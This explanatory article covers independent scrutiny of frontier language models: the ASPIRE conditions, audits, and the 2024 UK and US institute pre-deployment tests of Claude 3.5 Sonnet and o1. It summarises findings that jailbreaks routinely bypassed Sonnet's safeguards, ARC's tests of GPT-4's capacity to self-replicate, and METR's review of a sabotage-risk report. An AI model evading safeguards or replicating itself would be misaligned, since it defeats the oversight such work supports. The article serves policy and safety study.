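# External scrutiny of frontier language models: the 2023 ASPIRE conditions and the record of government pre-deployment testing

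## What external scrutiny of frontier language models means

External scrutiny of frontier language models is the examination of the most capable AI language models by people who do not work for the companies that build them. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it; ChatGPT runs on one. The outsiders may come from a government agency, a university, a nonprofit or a private firm. They look for dangerous abilities and faults, check the company's claims, and report their findings to people who make decisions about the model. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) proposed six conditions, abbreviated ASPIRE, that this work must meet to help hold AI companies publicly accountable: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Outside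 testing was then new and mostly informal. The UK and the US have since set up government institutes that test models before release, and their record can now be compared with the six conditions.

### How developers build a model

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. Training adjusts these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and retrain the model without the developer's knowledge. Some developers publish their weights anyway, but most leading ones guard them closely.

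The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces the base model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, learned at this stage to predict the next word in text from the internet. In post-training, the developer refines the base model, often by fine-tuning, which means further training on additional, more specific data. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and it can also teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

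Outside testers need to know how much fine-tuning changes what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the fine-tuned one on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, where they averaged 73.7% and 74.0%. Fine-tuning had changed how the model behaved but left its knowledge about the same. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may therefore still know how, and a tester who has access only to the refusing version may never find out. Since 2023, post-training has supplied a growing share of the gains in capability, as Bengio and colleagues report. A base model is therefore no longer a reliable guide to the most that the finished model can do.

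Refusal training is one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to keep a model from causing harm. Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers, and monitoring that detects abusive customers. The model, its filters, its chat window and its tools together make up an AI system. GPT-5 is a model, for instance, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with other software. The same model can behave quite differently behind different filters, so a test result for one set-up may not apply to another.

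A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The GPT-4 system card compared an early version, which followed instructions but had few safety measures, with the version that went on sale. OpenAI left the base model out of the comparison because the outside experts had found it hard to use, which is relevant to calls for access to base models. The most revealing version is often a "helpful-only" one, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse.

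### What counts as frontier, and what the developer decides

Anderljung and colleagues use "frontier models" to mean the most capable large language models. This definition sets no exact threshold, and others have set different ones. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from a first group of AI companies. These commitments, published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. They listed GPT-4 among the released models, so GPT-4 itself was not covered. A company behind the leaders could also have released its most powerful model yet without being committed to testing it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), made by a second group of companies that September, closed that gap by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

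Later definitions are more exact. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. They chose capability over computing power or spending because it is more closely related to risk. GPT-4 stopped qualifying long ago under that definition. Anderljung and colleagues, in the earlier *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), instead called a model frontier if there was good reason to suspect it had abilities that could severely threaten public safety. A model can stop meeting that definition because society's defences have improved, even if nobody has built a better model.

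External scrutiny is meant to inform a developer's decisions about a frontier model. The developer decides whether to train the model, whether to continue once training is under way, and whether and in what form to deploy it. After release, it can restrict the model by tightening safeguards or cutting off some users, or it can recall the model. Restriction and recall are practical only if the developer kept the weights private and gave customers access over the internet, because it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Deployment can also start before the public notices, since a developer may use the model inside the company before any customer sees it.

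### The paper and its definition

The ASPIRE paper has ten authors. Eight gave the Centre for the Governance of AI as an affiliation, and the other two were Lacey Strahm of OpenMined and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They presented it at a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2023. The paper is short, reports no experiments, and argues largely from other industries, including aviation, pharmaceuticals and accounting. Its authors wrote that they had kept their advice general because concrete recommendations would depend on the details and the political context. The six conditions are therefore easier to agree with than to apply, because they identify what to examine in a testing arrangement but mostly don't specify how much is enough.

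The paper defines external scrutiny as the involvement of people the developer does not employ in generating and distributing risk assessments and other information needed for good governance. A consultant whom the developer picks, pays and briefs counts as external under this definition; the fourth condition covers whether that consultant is independent. The definition also requires distributing information. A test whose results never leave the company may make the model safer, but it does not inform users, civil society or policymakers. The paper argues for involving outsiders because developers may misstate what they know, or may fail to look for risks.

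They had three kinds of information in mind:

- Capabilities, or what the model can do. This bears on which uses suit it and on how someone might misuse it.
- Controllability, or whether the model reliably acts as its users and developer intend. This bears on the chance of harm that nobody meant.
- Impacts, or what the model does to the world, for example by spreading disinformation or displacing workers. This can lead a company or a regulator to add safeguards or even recall the model.

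Testing before release is much better suited to capabilities and controllability than to impacts. A laboratory can measure how often a model makes things up. On OpenAI's internal tests, the launch version of GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding one kind of fabrication. A model's effect on an election can't be measured until people have used the model, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that researchers studying such effects need data from other parties, such as social media companies.

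The six conditions, in brief:

- Access: evaluators can reach the model, and the information about its making and use, that their questions require.
- Searching attitude: they hunt for faults and abilities that nobody has listed yet, as well as running standard tests.
- Proportionality to the risks: the more dangerous a model is likely to be, the more scrutiny it faces.
- Independence: the developer gives up some control over who the evaluators are, what they examine and what happens to the results.
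- Resources: evaluators have the time, money and computing power to do the job properly.
- Expertise: between them they have broad enough knowledge for a general-purpose technology, and deep knowledge where a particular danger calls for it.

### Red-teaming, evaluation, audit and research access

External scrutiny takes several forms, and people often use their names loosely. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model behave badly, as an attacker would. OpenAI began recruiting outsiders for this in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and engaged more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. Red-teaming is better at showing that a fault exists than at showing how common it is, and the results depend heavily on who does the attacking. OpenAI conceded that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this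 probably influenced what they tested and how they interpreted the risks.

A model evaluation is more of a measurement, in which the tester sets tasks and records how well the model does. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, evaluates how much models can do on their own. METR's *Evaluation reports* includes GPT-5, which it tested in partnership with the developer in August 2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which it tested in March 2025 with no company involvement. An outside evaluation therefore does not always need the developer's consent, but without it the tester can use only what is available to the public.

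An audit checks whether a developer lives up to a standard or a claim. Brundage and colleagues separate verification, which establishes whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. They define an audit of a frontier developer as one that does both and relies on deep access to non-public information. In early 2026 they judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist. The closest example they found was METR's review of a report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. They placed the review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR published it in October 2025 and a similar one, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026.

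Independent research access is the loosest of these arrangements. Outsiders get more access than ordinary customers and use it to study their own questions, without having to deliver a verdict on the model. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gave METR some non-public access and credits for computing time to support its research on how to evaluate models.

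### The setting in late 2023

When the ASPIRE paper appeared, governments had committed money and made promises but had done little testing. The British government had set aside £100 million for an expert taskforce. Anderljung and colleagues describe this as funding for neutral risk assessment, which slightly simplifies the history. The original announcement, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, referred to accelerating the country's own capability in the technology. By September the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its job was to evaluate risk. Its first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), called for a neutral third party to develop the tests, since otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework".

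In the United States, 15 companies had signed the White House commitments. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for July, and Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability for September. The signatories promised internal and external red-teaming of major new models, with help from independent experts. But the September text let the companies design that testing and did not assign any outside body to check it. The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to require that independent experts be involved in designing and testing foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

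The early outside testing of GPT-4 shows roughly how far the practice had developed. OpenAI gave early access to its red-teamers and to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet. ARC had only early versions of the model, however, and could not fine-tune them. The version that OpenAI released could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgment would require further experiments on the final model, including fine-tuning by ARC.

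METR later asked people, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, not to describe its work on GPT-4 or Claude as an audit. The testers had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Nobody had formally expected the results to inform the decision to release.

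## The argument that developers' own reports are not enough

Anderljung and colleagues make their case for outside scrutiny in about a page, and it comes down to four steps:

1. Governing frontier models well requires reliable information about them.
2. Developers have reasons to hide what they know about their models, and reasons not to look too hard in the first place.
3. Outsiders can check what developers claim and find things that developers missed.
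4. Outsiders must therefore take part in producing the information.

The first three steps do not quite establish that outsiders are necessary. Outsiders could be useful but unnecessary if developers could earn trust by publishing more or by giving their own safety teams more independence, so the argument works only if those alternatives are not enough.

Most of this reasoning is older than ChatGPT. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) noted that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company was following its own. They proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. An example is "we ran these tests before release and the model failed one in fifty", whereas "we take safety seriously" is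 too vague to test. One of their ten recommendations covered outside auditing, but they asked only for a task force to research how to conduct and fund it. Two of the later ASPIRE authors, Anderljung and Emma Bluemke, contributed to the report.

Two years later Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in fields such as finance, food and health care. They criticized AI policy for focusing on audits that companies commission, pay for and control themselves. The ASPIRE paper's account of independence draws on theirs.

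### Does good governance need information?

Anderljung and colleagues say that reliable information is close to necessary for good governance, though far from sufficient. It lets users choose between systems, campaigners press for particular standards, and lawmakers aim their rules at real dangers.

External scrutiny of frontier models seems close to necessary, though governments can do some things without it. They could make developers pay for any harm their models cause, or forbid training above a certain amount of computing power. But a court would still need evidence that the model caused the harm, and somebody would have to decide where to set the limit.

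Societies also learn from disasters. The United States began requiring approval before medicines could be sold only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation standards rose sharply after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Brundage and colleagues, who collected these cases in their 2026 paper on auditing, want AI to improve without a catastrophe to prompt it. The premise is therefore about learning before harm occurs, which matters most for harms too severe to learn about by experience, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

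### Reasons to hide, and reasons not to look

The ASPIRE paper's example of concealment is the tobacco industry, whose companies hid evidence of harm and made fraudulent safety claims for about fifty years. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes how they did it. The companies had known for decades that their products were addictive and caused cancer. They put lawyers in charge of some of the research to keep the findings secret. They also paid leading academics to study other causes of cancer and heart disease, and publicised the results. This distracting research could be technically sound, so peer reviewers had nothing to object to.

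Tobacco companies made promises too. Under the British government's first voluntary agreement with the industry, in 1972, cigarette packs carried "health hints" such as advice to leave a long stub. A 1989 planning document written for a major UK-based tobacco company showed that the companies knew such agreements did not work. The companies kept promoting the agreements, partly to prevent binding rules. In 1999 the US Department of Justice sued the industry under an anti-racketeering law. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in a 1,653-page opinion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

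AI differs from tobacco in one way that favours the developers. A model that makes things up or deletes a customer's files is a worse product, so its developer gains by finding and fixing the fault. A developer is more tempted to keep quiet when the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer, such as the target of a cyberattack. Gilmore and colleagues, however, warn against treating tobacco as a special case. In their view, a company's interest in profit conflicts with the public interest whatever the company sells, and the product only determines how much harm follows. If they are right, AI developers face the same conflict, though that doesn't mean they have behaved in the same way.

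Raji and colleagues write that Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation campaigns. These are only two cases, but both involve the people a system of internal checks would rely on.

The strongest part of the argument holds even if every AI company is honest. A developer can fail to report a problem without lying if it never looked for it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a release can go ahead on schedule. Even a well-intentioned developer will miss things, because a language model has too many possible behaviours and uses for one company to explore, and its inner workings are hard to understand.

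### What outsiders have found

Outside audits have found companies whose practice didn't match their statements. Facebook had said it would stop discriminating against minority users when delivering job and housing advertisements, but Raji and colleagues report that repeated audits showed it was still doing so.

Outsiders have also found faults that nobody was measuring. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested face-recognition software but for years did not compare its accuracy across demographic groups. An outside audit called Gender Shades then drew attention to the problem. Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. This example supports the premise but also qualifies it, since NIST was itself an outsider to the companies that made the software and had missed the fault because it had not tested for it.

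For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues point to the British and American government institutes, whose tests before release identified safety problems that developers then fixed. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, reports that re-running a developer's own tests often reveals mistakes in how the developer ran or scored them, or results that change when someone slightly rewords a question. The Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, has no obvious motive to exaggerate its members' errors.

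Independent review is also ordinary practice in other fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that an international standard on risk assessment explicitly calls for it. For frontier AI, though, the paper finds little agreement on how outsiders should conduct their assessments, how much they should cover, or what anyone should do with the results. The evidence suggests that outsiders can find problems, but how often they do depends on how the review is arranged.

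### Could developers publish more, or test better themselves?

Publishing developers' test results, methods and safety policies in full would not be enough to replace external scrutiny, though it would be the simplest way to let anyone check them. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons in their 2026 paper: many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and interpreting them takes expertise. A full account of a model's safeguards would help people get round them, and a detailed description of how a model could assist a weapons maker is dangerous in itself. Developers already withhold some information on these grounds.

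Publishing a report also doesn't let readers check whether the developer softened or left out its worst results. An auditor with access to confidential material could read the whole record and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, as the 2020 report had already proposed. The public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer.

The case for internal teams is stronger, because they know the model, have full access to it and can begin testing while it is still in training. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it. In its view, internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring a fresh look and have three roles: confirming that the developer's tests support its conclusions, retesting the model with different methods of their own, and providing specialist expertise that the developer lacks.

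Anderljung and colleagues would agree with most of this. They also hold developers primarily responsible for the safety of their models, and Raji and colleagues object only to relying on internal audits *alone*. The main disagreement is over who decides when and how deeply outsiders test. The Forum's report describes developers engaging outsiders "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It also allows sufficiently independent employees to carry out some of the open-ended testing. Such an employee may be an excellent tester, but a regulator who doubts the company's word has no more reason to believe one of its departments than another. Outsiders are needed because other people need findings that the developer could not have shaped, not because outsiders are better at testing.

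The tobacco case suggests one more alternative, which is disclosure through whistleblowers and litigation. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of tobacco companies at scientific events, recounts how the industry's internal documents came out this way. No appointed evaluator found them, so the case is better evidence for the motive to conceal than for the remedy that the ASPIRE paper proposes. Whistleblowers and courts can reveal what a company knows, but they took decades in this case, and they can't reveal what the company never tried to learn.

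This leaves open which outsiders should do the work. Brundage and colleagues favour mainly private auditors working under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace, and that no single institution should hold too much power over AI. But private auditors need clients, and the best-known audit failure of recent decades began with an auditor that was unwilling to lose a valuable one.

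### Enron and the danger of false security

Enron was an American energy company with a market value of more than $60 billion at the end of 2000. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing. According to Raji and colleagues, many people believe that those fees, and the fear of losing them, contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The New York Review of Books reported that several thousand employees lost their jobs almost at once. Many also lost most of their retirement savings, because the company had encouraged them to invest them in its shares.

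Anderljung and colleagues trace the failure to auditors who lacked independence from Enron's management and had reasons not to criticise it, to formulaic auditing standards, and to an oversight committee short of expertise and resources. Four of the six ASPIRE conditions correspond to these faults: independence, a searching attitude, expertise and resources. Andersen was one of several checks that failed. *The Fall of Enron* (Healy and Palepu, 2003) examines how incentive problems among a range of market intermediaries contributed.

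A bad audit can be worse than none. Suppose that 10 models in every 100 have a serious fault. A careful evaluator catches 8 of the 10 and passes the other 92 models, so about 2% of the models it passes are faulty. A careless or captive evaluator passes everything, so 10% of the models it passes are faulty. If both issue the same certificate, a hospital choosing a model can't tell them apart. Without a certificate, the hospital would know that nobody had checked the model, but with one it may take precautions suited to a 2% risk while facing a 10% risk.

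The damage comes from people trusting the work more than it deserves, which can happen even when auditors are honest. Brundage and colleagues explain that financial auditors speak of an "expectations gap" because the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors have a more modest task in mind. Companies can widen the gap on purpose. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal challenges over how the company had collected its photographs of faces.

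Bad scrutiny can also use up effort that would do more good elsewhere. Raji and colleagues cite a study of restaurant grading across ten jurisdictions, in which grading drew inspectors away from more serious safety hazards. Something similar could happen if a developer's few biosecurity experts spent the weeks before a release answering an evaluator's checklist.

### Information is not yet accountability

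Anderljung and colleagues admit that even well-designed scrutiny is unlikely to identify all the important risks, and that people may put too much faith in it. They add that scrutiny has an effect only if it changes important decisions, which may require regulators and the public to have more power over developers than they had in 2023.

This last concession matters a good deal for a paper with "publicly accountable" in its title. Accountability means that someone must answer for the findings and can be made to act on them, but the six conditions mostly concern the quality of information about what a model can do and who gets to see it. An evaluator could meet all six, report a grave danger to the right people, and still see the developer release the model unchanged. The outside testers of GPT-4 were in roughly that position, since nobody had formally expected their results to inform the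 release. The 2020 report similarly warned that verifying claims would not be enough without governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Tobacco shows how far action can lag behind evidence. The Royal College of Physicians published *Smoking and health* in 1962, yet British law did not require health warnings on cigarette packs until 1991, and those covered only 6% of the pack. In the American case, Judge Kessler found decades of deception but imposed only minor sanctions, as the Los Angeles Times reported. She did order the companies to publish corrective statements. After years of appeals, the first of these appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, eleven years after the ruling, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

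Disclosing a product's faults can sometimes discipline a company without a court. Shares in the drug company SuperGen plummeted after the US Food and Drug Administration revealed that it had overstated how safe and effective its cancer drug was. Raji and colleagues also credit outside studies of algorithms with prompting recalls, redesigns and voluntary moratoriums. This pressure works best when customers or investors stand to lose from the fault. They have much less reason to leave over a danger to strangers, so findings about such dangers have to reach someone with the power to delay or change a release.

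## How governments came to test models before release

Governments are the obvious recipients of findings about dangers to third parties, and in late 2023 the British and American governments began producing such findings themselves. In November 2023, around the AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, the British government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) the same week and placed it inside the standards agency NIST. Neither institute had a legal right to see a model before its release, so both had to ask developers for access.

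Developers were slow to allow testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet given UK AISI access to a model before release, and that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to implement. Developers had an interest in saying so, but the tests later that year partly supported his claim. A model close to release is still changing, and testers may get a version with faults that the public never sees.

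The American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. The agreements were voluntary and provided for testing before and after release.

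### How the two joint tests worked

Within four months the two institutes had tested two models together and published the results. Anthropic released the first, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December. Each developer received the initial findings before releasing its model.

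Each institute ran its own tests and shared its findings with the other. They tested both models in three areas: biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested safeguards, but only Sonnet's. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public product, so testing its safeguards would not have reliably shown how well the public product was protected.

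The procedure for Sonnet had four steps, as US AISI and UK AISI describe it in their technical report:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and read the results, looking for problems that were holding the model back.
2. They changed the prompts and the test environment to fix those problems.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote the report.

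Testing o1 took five steps. Problems remained after the full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks, fixed what they could and ran everything again. The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so US AISI and UK AISI (2024) added simple ways for it to recover from such errors. They cautioned that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher.

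This preparation is a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that finds the answer but submits it in the wrong format fails the test even though it has the ability, and a real attacker would soon correct the format. The practice tasks have to be separate from the scored ones because testers who tune their set-up on the scored tasks can inflate the results. UK AISI did not keep the two entirely separate. After the full Sonnet run, it fixed a tool that kept timing out, added a missing detail to the prompt, and counted some correct answers that the model had submitted in the wrong format.

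In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent, working towards a goal through a series of actions on a virtual computer. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it and included the result in the next message. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. Its tools could include a command line, the programming language Python, a file editor and, for hacking tasks, a program that takes compiled software apart for study.

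The hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. US AISI used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 such challenges from four professional-level competitions. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 written by its own staff and outside specialists. Public challenges come with records of how human competitors did, but private ones are less likely to have appeared in the model's training data.

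The main measure was "Pass@10", the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. It produces much higher scores than a single attempt would. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The institutes considered this fair for tasks where a user can easily tell whether the model has succeeded, since the user can keep trying until it does. A hacker, for example, may need to get into a system only once.

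### What the tests found

The institutes compared each new model with models already on sale. They compared Sonnet with its earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Sonnet. The main scores come from the technical reports and from two shorter summaries by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The score of the best comparison model is in brackets.

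| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges, ten attempts (US) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level, ten attempts (UK) | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level, ten attempts (UK) | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
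| General reasoning (UK) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The scores for improving a machine-learning model run from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the largest improvement humans had achieved). The other figures are percentages of tasks solved.

The institutes concluded that o1 performed about as well as the comparison models except in cryptography, where it did better. On Cybench, it solved every challenge that any other model solved and three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts and another only once. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes.

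Many of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. Sonnet's lead at the apprentice level is five tasks to four, out of 14. Even o1's ten-point lead on Cybench is only four challenges, and the standard error on each score was about eight points. The standard error measures how much a score might have changed if the testers had drawn different tasks. It doesn't include the effect of a different agent design, which the institutes acknowledged could also change the results.

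The same upgraded Sonnet appears in both technical reports, which gives a rough idea of how stable the measurements were. It scored 32.5% on Cybench in the first report and 35% in the second. Its score on UK AISI's apprentice tasks rose from 36% to 46%, though the first report used 14 such tasks and the second used 13. Readers can therefore compare models within one report but should not compare scores across the two. The apprentice score for o1 is also inconsistent, at 46% in the technical report's opening summary but 36% in its detailed results and in the shorter summary.

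In biology, US AISI used five of the eight multiple-choice question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks such as interpreting DNA sequences and finding faults in laboratory procedures. Sonnet did much worse than PhD-level experts at planning cloning experiments, understanding procedures and reading figures. It roughly matched them at reading tables and did slightly better at analysing sequences. The human experts had been free to use their own tools, and US AISI gave the model bioinformatics software for the sequence and cloning questions. The software had no clear effect on the cloning scores but significantly improved the sequence scores, so a test without it would have understated what a user could do with the model. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

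The safeguard results were the least favorable to the developer. US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked on Sonnet. UK AISI used private jailbreaks as well and could routinely get around the safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' systems, and that a developer may have protections besides the ones they tested. The public learned of these results after Anthropic had released the model.

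### What a comparison with older models can establish

Comparisons with released models also helped in judging the risk of releasing a new one. GPT-4o, for example, had been on the market for months, so people had some idea of how much harm it did. If a new model is no better than GPT-4o at hacking, its release probably adds little to the danger. The institutes deliberately tuned their agents to suit Sonnet, which if anything exaggerated its lead over other companies' models. A result that put Sonnet about level with them on a dangerous skill was therefore more reassuring than it would have been in a neutral comparison. The o1 tests were more likely to underestimate the model, because the version tested was faulty and may have performed below o1's full ability.

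This reasoning becomes weaker over time. Each of ten successive models could be only slightly more capable than the last and pass a comparison with its predecessor, yet the tenth could be far more dangerous than the first. Someone also has to decide what level of ability is too high. The institutes did not set that level in 2024, and they explicitly told readers not to take the results as a judgment on whether either model was safe or fit for release.

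The testers also acknowledged that they had only a short period of access. They spent less on running the models than it would have cost to pay a person for the same work, so a determined attacker with more money might get better results. UK AISI rated hacking tasks from level 0 (no skill) to level 6 (the skill of a well-resourced nation state). Most of its tasks were at levels 1 and 2, two were at level 4, and none were higher, so it said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

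Fully automatic tests also miss what a model and a person can do together. For Sonnet, UK AISI tried to measure some of this with what it called task-based probing. When the model failed at a task, a specialist gave it a hint or corrected a step and let it continue, to find the least help the model needed to succeed. A model that needs only one hint may be useful to a moderately skilled criminal even if its automatic score is zero. For o1, US AISI had experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read the records of the hacking tests and judge how realistic the tasks were.

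All these scores are now out of date, because both models are two years old and far behind the current frontier. The reports are still worth reading for their method, because they let outsiders see what the institutes tried, how often it worked and how sure they were.

### New names and new priorities

In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, keeping the same initials, and directed it towards serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

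The American change went further. The Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research, as the innovation-policy organisation SSTI reported. Its tasks included helping industry develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers. The center's current mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, assigns it unclassified testing for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and resist foreign regulation that the US considers burdensome.

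CAISI can still test models well with that mission, but its tasks are in tension, because it has to find faults in American companies' products and also help those companies prosper abroad. Some of its published work covers Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that June. Both have public weights, so CAISI needed no permission to test them.

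On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release.

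The announcement shows that the practice had become more routine since 2024. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which deals with AI and national security.

### Executive Order 14409

A month later the White House created a second route for government testing. President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying that he disliked parts of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allowed 30 days for government review. The unsigned draft had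 allowed 90, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

The order is mostly about defending computer systems. Its third section covers AI models, and the text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to do two things, in consultation with other parts of the government. They were to develop a way to measure models' hacking abilities, including a classified threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a model a "covered frontier model". They were also to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a company could:

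- ask the government whether a model it was developing counted as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early, so that they could use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Summaries of the order disagree about which release the 30 days precede. *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes developers submitting their systems 30 days before public deployment and calls this a requirement, although the process is voluntary. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) instead counts the 30 days back from release to trusted partners. Roll Call's account matches the order, under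 which developers can give the government access "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners".

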